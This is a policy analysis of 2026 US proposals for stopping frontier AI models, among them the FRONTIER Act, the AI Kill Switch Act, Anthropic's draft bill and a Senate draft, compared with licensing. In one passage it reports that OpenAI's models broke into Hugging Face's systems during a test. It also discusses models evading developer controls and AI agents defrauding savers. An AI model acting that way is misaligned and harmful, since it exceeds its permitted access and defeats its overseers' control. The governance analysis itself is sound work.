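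The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It doesn't forbid officials from requiring a license under another law, as Lutnick did. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary route. A developer can still decline the review, but it might then receive a letter like Anthropic's. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the arrangement as "voluntary in form".

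Officials finished the detailed framework by early August but didn't publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models and doesn't restrict them after release.

The exclusion applies to the releases that are hardest to reverse, and to capable open models from China such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models, because it depends on companies that want to cooperate with Washington (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

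Only participating companies were to receive the framework's details. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that has read the rules can prepare for them while it trains a model, but a smaller competitor may not learn of a requirement until it is ready to release.

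Semafor's *View*, a column on the framework, acknowledged that nobody approves drugs by secret methods. But it argued that there was little to hide yet, because the science of AI safety is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, and that the reviews mainly give the government advance notice of what is coming. This argument makes sense for a voluntary preview but is weaker if officials also use the results to decide which companies need a license.

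OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review before its September release, and Altman called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results or reveal that a review took place.

On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. The Accord doesn't require them to get permission for a release.

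### India's advisory and Lutnick's letter compared

| | India, March 2024 | United States, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Under-testing / unreliable" AI, with neither term defined | Two named models, with no general test |
| Notice | Immediate effect, with a report due in 15 days | Immediate effect, three days after release |
| Appeal | No procedure in the advisory | Anthropic negotiated with Commerce, and a customer sued |
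| Exempt | Startups, according to the minister but not the text | US citizens and permanent residents on paper; from June 26, listed organizations using Mythos 5 |

India's definition could cover almost any AI product. Lutnick's made clear which models he meant but gave other developers no guidance. India's vague wording probably did less damage than Lutnick's order, because the ministry had little legal power to enforce its requirement and soon dropped it. Anthropic had to obey Lutnick's order at once because it faced criminal penalties under an established law.

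The people affected also had different chances to object. Indian founders could read the advisory and criticize its wording in public. Lutnick's letter was private until Bloomberg published it four days later, and Anthropic's customers had no part in the negotiations. One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. Such a suit is hard to win because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from most ordinary judicial review.

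## Frontier AI bills before Congress in 2026

When a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, no federal law set out when the government may stop an AI model. Members of Congress and Anthropic soon proposed several such laws. Most would let developers release a model without permission but let a cabinet secretary or a judge stop it if it threatened enough harm. Senators had asked in 2023 which systems should need a license, but by late 2026 Congress was mostly arguing about who may stop a model and what they must prove first.

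The White House had already turned against licensing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials had compared their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". But President Trump postponed his executive order in May because he didn't want a regulatory "blocker" to the US lead over China, and the version he signed in June doesn't authorize licensing.

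### Three sizes of developer in the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to override state AI laws, and that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded Trahan to join him. They started with a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. According to a forum post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the July bill keeps the core of that draft but drops its sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

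The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward that total, a question that Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill left open. The act sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table.

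| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a covered model | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

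A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a covered model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the Commerce Department has no power to reject it because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is less like a license than it sounds. A company that doesn't file would pay $10,000 a day.

Under the revenue test, a developer with no revenue avoids some of the July bill's requirements, however much it spends. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a forum post about the earlier draft, pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a startup with more than $3 billion in funding but no revenue. If it trained a model above the compute threshold, it would have to report incidents under the July bill, but it wouldn't have to register or send Commerce the regular summaries of internal risks required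 of large developers.

The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Only Congress could lower the compute threshold if better algorithms made that necessary, as Altman had thought they might.

### A license for the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would create one license, for the organizations that check the very large developers. A verifier would apply to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, prove its independence from the AI industry, and submit its proposed tests and methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if the safeguards on models it had verified proved inadequate, unless the verifier had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

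The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, considering the size and probability of both. Gary Marcus asked for a similar comparison in 2023, but he wanted companies to pass it before releasing a product widely. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that fails would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it plans to do, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the plan is adequate. Commerce would receive the results. The bill doesn't explicitly require the company to follow the verifier's advice or hold back the model, although Commerce's regulations might.

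Ben Lorica, who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, sees a danger in private testing firms. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), he compares them to the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities before the financial crisis while being paid by the banks that issued them. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has a long tradition of testing how products fail.

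His comparison fits the FRONTIER Act fairly well, because the developer would choose its own verifier. The threat of losing a license should discourage lenient assessments. But the bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over the disasters they were hired to help prevent, which removes another reason to be strict.

There may also be too few verifiers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the checking at first, because no independent private market for it exists yet. The bill instead delays the duty until a year after Commerce licenses the first verifier able to take on the work. If no suitable organization applied, the largest developers would face only the yearly audit, which tests whether they follow their own frameworks.

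Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits for frontier developers, had criticized the June draft but called the July bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement on Capitol Releases. She liked its auditing rules and its narrower limits on state law.

### How the Commerce Secretary could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would give its main power to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict any covered model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", including models still in development and models a company uses only internally. The power would apply to every frontier developer, so Safe Superintelligence would be subject to it if it had trained a covered model.

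The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger were too urgent. The table shows the longest a case could take.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, and it takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for sending a copy to Congress |
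| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Latest decision on a request made on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order expires unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| About 135 | A final order expires unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. This isn't a demanding standard, and the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses runs the hearing. Once the Secretary issues a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because the judge disagrees with it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

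Had the bill been law during the June 2026 suspension, Lutnick would have had to explain the danger to Anthropic in writing, state what would end the order, and notify Congress within three days. But he lifted his controls after 18 days, when the order would still have been provisional. Courts could have reviewed that order only on constitutional grounds. A customer's claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Act, like the one Legion LegalTech made under export law, would have had to wait. The bill also requires publication only of final orders, renewals and rescissions, so a provisional order that expired could stay private, as Lutnick's letter was meant to.

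Anthropic's defense that other models could find the same vulnerabilities might not have helped either, because the bill's exclusion for publicly available information applies only if the public can get it from a source "other than a foundation model".

The sponsors wanted to prevent another improvised order. Under the bill, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the process it sets out. But Lutnick had cited a different risk, that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A future Secretary could cite it again and argue that export law still applies.

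### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23. The bill would require a developer to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down its system. The Department of Homeland Security could order the developer to use that ability in an emergency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

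Rep. Ted Lieu's bill would cover only systems that meet two tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). The computing used to train the system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and a company that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Because the first threshold is set in dollars, the amount of computing needed to reach it rises as computing gets cheaper. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, as Heim and Koessler's source estimates, $100 million will pay for four times as much training in four years.

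The revenue test makes even less sense for an emergency power. A new system has no revenue from the previous year, so on a strict reading the bill wouldn't cover it at release, when people know least about how it behaves. Regulators could avoid this by treating each new version as part of an older product.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The bill might not have covered that attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, because it applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, covers development and internal use. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, also wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER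 Act* (Kelley, 2026).

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would define which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) mentions loss of control as one example of an emergency. Companies would pay up to $2 million a day for lacking a working kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. No one would need permission to release a system, but a strict kill-switch rule could in effect forbid publishing the weights of a covered system, because the developer couldn't shut down other people's copies.

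### Anthropic's draft and its trigger

In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill in Congress. As Reuters summarized a report by Politico, the draft would let the government block a model only when the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from one of three causes:

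- the creation or release of a biological weapon
- a cyberattack
- a model evading its developer's controls

The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and the draft would bar any other department from suspending one. Independent evaluators, registered with Commerce and possibly paid by the developers, would assess the models periodically. If they found an imminent risk from one of the listed causes, they would have 72 hours to report it.

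Anthropic has an obvious interest in these terms, because Lutnick's letter took effect with no judge involved and the draft would prevent a repeat. Requiring a judge could still be a good idea, since a company that lost its main product overnight knows what the existing process lacks. But Anthropic also helped choose which dangers would justify stopping its models.

The numbers are far below OpenAI's own standard for severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The words "imminent" and "risk" in Anthropic's trigger are hard to interpret. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people in the next year. On average that means 100 deaths, twice the threshold, but a judge might not call a 1% chance over a year imminent. A model that will almost certainly injure 40 people next week is below the threshold.

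The FRONTIER Act uses the same two numbers and has the same problem with probability, since it requires a "foreseeable and material" risk without specifying how large the risk must be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending" one. A lawyer could argue that a risk is present as soon as a dangerous model exists, even if an attack is years away. On that reading, the Secretary could act on a model's capabilities alone. Congress would do well to clarify the definition before a court has to interpret it.

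### What the trigger leaves out

The FRONTIER Act lists more causes than Anthropic's draft. They include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The harm must come from a single incident. The table shows how both triggers would apply to hypothetical cases, assuming the danger is imminent and the law covers the model.

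| Case | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives terrorists unpublished help with a virus that could kill thousands | Yes | Yes |
| A model gives the same help with a nerve gas | No | Yes |
| AI agents without human oversight trick savers out of $2 billion in one scheme | Probably only if they had escaped their developer's control | Yes, as theft by false pretense |
| An AI cyberattack on a hospital network would injure 40 people and cost $600 million | No | No |
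| Chatbots spread a rumor that wipes $50 billion off share prices | No | No |
| A chatbot sways two million voters with false claims | No | No |

The FRONTIER Act doesn't cover the share-price case because spreading a rumor isn't a listed cause and the bill doesn't count a fall in share value as property damage. The case of the two million voters meets none of the bill's requirements, since nobody dies, no property is lost, and persuading people isn't a listed cause.

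Influence on beliefs therefore isn't a trigger in either text. Published accounts of the Kill Switch Act and the Senate's draft don't mention it, although the federal agency that would write the Kill Switch Act's definitions could conceivably include some form of it. Persuasion would matter only as a means to something else. If a model talked an engineer into revealing a password and then shut down a power grid, the government could act because of the cyberattack. The savers lose their money because an AI deceives them, but a model that lost them the same amount by making honest arguments for a bad investment would not be committing theft.

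Lawmakers have good reasons to leave mass persuasion out of these bills. An order to stop a model because it persuades too well would raise First Amendment objections that China's rule does not face. The consequences of persuasion are also hard to measure in deaths or dollars. But mass persuasion is a real harm, and other laws would have to address it. The FRONTIER Act would let states protect minors from AI and keep using consumer protection law against companies that deploy it.

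Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. He also thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The government's power to block is indeed weaker in Anthropic's draft, which lists fewer dangers and requires the government to persuade a judge before acting.

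### The Senate draft and the autumn plans

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating another bill in September. Their draft would create a duty of care requiring companies to design the most capable models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests.

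Cruz has taken part in this even though he asked Altman in 2025 how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be. He can oppose routine approvals and still support a power to block a particular model. He has said he is concerned about biological and nuclear threats. Klobuchar wants to require developers to work with government experts to test their models.

OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules in September. That call is consistent with Altman's rejection of prior approval, because a law can require tests, reports and security without making anyone wait for permission.

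Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published a framework for frontier AI this autumn. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute had attacked CAIP's licensing law as unconstitutional, but the institute was more open to a federal framework in general. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, Londono (2026) thinks a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state rules. He considers a patchwork of state laws costly, confusing and self-defeating.

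Overriding state law has been as contentious as the power to block. The June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override in the July bill has no time limit but covers only transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The section on auditing would also stop states from making developers obtain "certification" or "other approval" to limit catastrophic risks before they train or release a model. If Congress passed the bill, states could no longer license frontier models for that purpose, and the federal government wouldn't license them either.

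On November 19 Trahan outlined a revision that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do. This would address an objection from Lieu, who rejects any bill that makes federal standards a maximum. Lieu is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer announced a separate plan the same day (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

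On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined rules that went well beyond his company's October draft. Under the outline, as described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. This requirement comes close to a license if a public authority decides whether companies have met the thresholds.

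Common Dreams found his outline more detailed and more explicit about limits than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Representative Greg Casar still considered it too weak, writing, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Lorica thinks such bans and pauses need clearer definitions. He asks whether a company would break a ban on self-improving AI if it used a coding agent to improve its training software.

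| Proposal | Covers | Trigger for stopping a model | Who decides | Permission needed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Imminent catastrophic risk from a listed cause | Commerce Secretary | No, but large developers must register |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems above $100 million in training cost and $500 million in revenue | Emergencies such as loss of control | Homeland Security | No |
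| Senate draft | Most capable models | The government judges a model unsafe | The government, subject to court challenge | Not settled |
| Anthropic's October draft | Most powerful models | Imminent risk from one of three causes | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | No |
| Amodei's November outline | Advanced models | A model fails safety testing | The government | Possibly, through the safety thresholds |

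### Prior licensing or a power to block

The main attraction of a power to block models is speed, because a license delays every model in order to stop a few. A rough estimate of what that delay would cost can start from Kumar and Manning's median forecast, which implies about 34 new models above 10²⁶ operations in 2028. If a license review held up each one for three months, and each month cost companies and their customers $50 million, the total would be $5.1 billion for 102 months of delay. Suppose also that one of the 34 models is dangerous and that licensing makes the government 20 percentage points more likely to stop it in time. Licensing would then be worth the delay only if that model would do more than $25.5 billion in damage ($5.1 billion divided by 0.2).

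These figures are invented, but they show what the argument depends on. A license is hard to justify for harms near the bills' $1 billion threshold and easy to justify for a pandemic. The case for one is also stronger if the review takes only two weeks, or if the government would almost always use a power to block too late.

The bills differ in how fast the government could act once a danger appears. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and hold a hearing later, which makes sense if an AI agent is spreading across computer networks. Anthropic's draft requires a judge's order first. Federal judges can issue emergency orders within hours, but government lawyers need evidence to present. Requiring an order would make a mistaken or vindictive suspension less likely, and it is closer to the rule in *Freedman v. Maryland*, where the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court.

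The burden of proof may matter more than speed. A license applicant has to show that its model is safe enough, whereas a government that only has the power to block models has to show that a model is dangerous. OpenAI has treated some models as high-risk because it couldn't rule out a dangerous capability, and a licensing agency could refuse permission for the same reason. But a Commerce Secretary who could show only that a danger couldn't be ruled out would probably fail to prove a "foreseeable and material" risk. OpenAI could therefore rate a model Critical, as it did GPT-6 Astra, while the government had no legal ground to block it.

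A developer knows more about its model than anyone else. Under a license, it must share that knowledge to get permission, but if the government only has the power to block a model, it has to find out for itself. The FRONTIER Act is meant to give the government more of this information through verifiers, incident reports and summaries of internal risks. This should work much better for the largest companies than for a startup that only has to report incidents. Purser warns that oversight will get harder even for good evaluators. "As the models are getting more powerful, it's harder to conduct oversight of them," she told the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

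A government power to block AI systems is usually cheaper for small developers than a license requirement, because they pay nothing until the government uses it. To get a license, a startup must pay for lawyers and tests and go months without income. But a blocking order may hurt a startup more than a large company. During a 45-day suspension, OpenAI could keep selling older models, while a company with one model might go bankrupt before its case reached a judge. The FRONTIER Act requires clear conditions for lifting an order, which would reduce this danger.

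The case for licensing is strongest when nobody can undo the harm, such as after a developer has published a dangerous model's weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order suspending a model also covers modified versions and later models trained largely on its answers. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so an unconnected group abroad could keep using the model. A narrower law could therefore require permission only for publishing the weights of the most capable models. For services that a company can still switch off, it could rely on a power to block them.

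Congress could also choose something between the two. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a framework that would require the Commerce Department's AI testing center to evaluate a model before release. The center couldn't block the model, and the developer could release it if the center missed a deadline. The reviewers noted that the rule would be only as strong as the center's capacity. They also suggested that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess. If Congress combined a deadline like this with a power to block, the government would see evidence before release but couldn't delay a model indefinitely.

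### The next Congress

These bills, like the 2025 bill, will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Lieu, who will join the House leadership in January, wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends.

In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will be four votes short of the 60 that most Senate bills need, and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed in both chambers to override a veto. Trump prefers "self-policing" by the companies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan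 interest in several areas but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Until January 2029, Trump's appointees would decide whether to use the powers in any bill he signed. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop a dangerous model but wouldn't require it, so the model would stay available if the Secretary did nothing. A license requirement would keep the model off the market until an agency approved it. Democrats who distrust the administration could reasonably prefer a license for that reason, although it would also let the same officials hold up a company they disliked.
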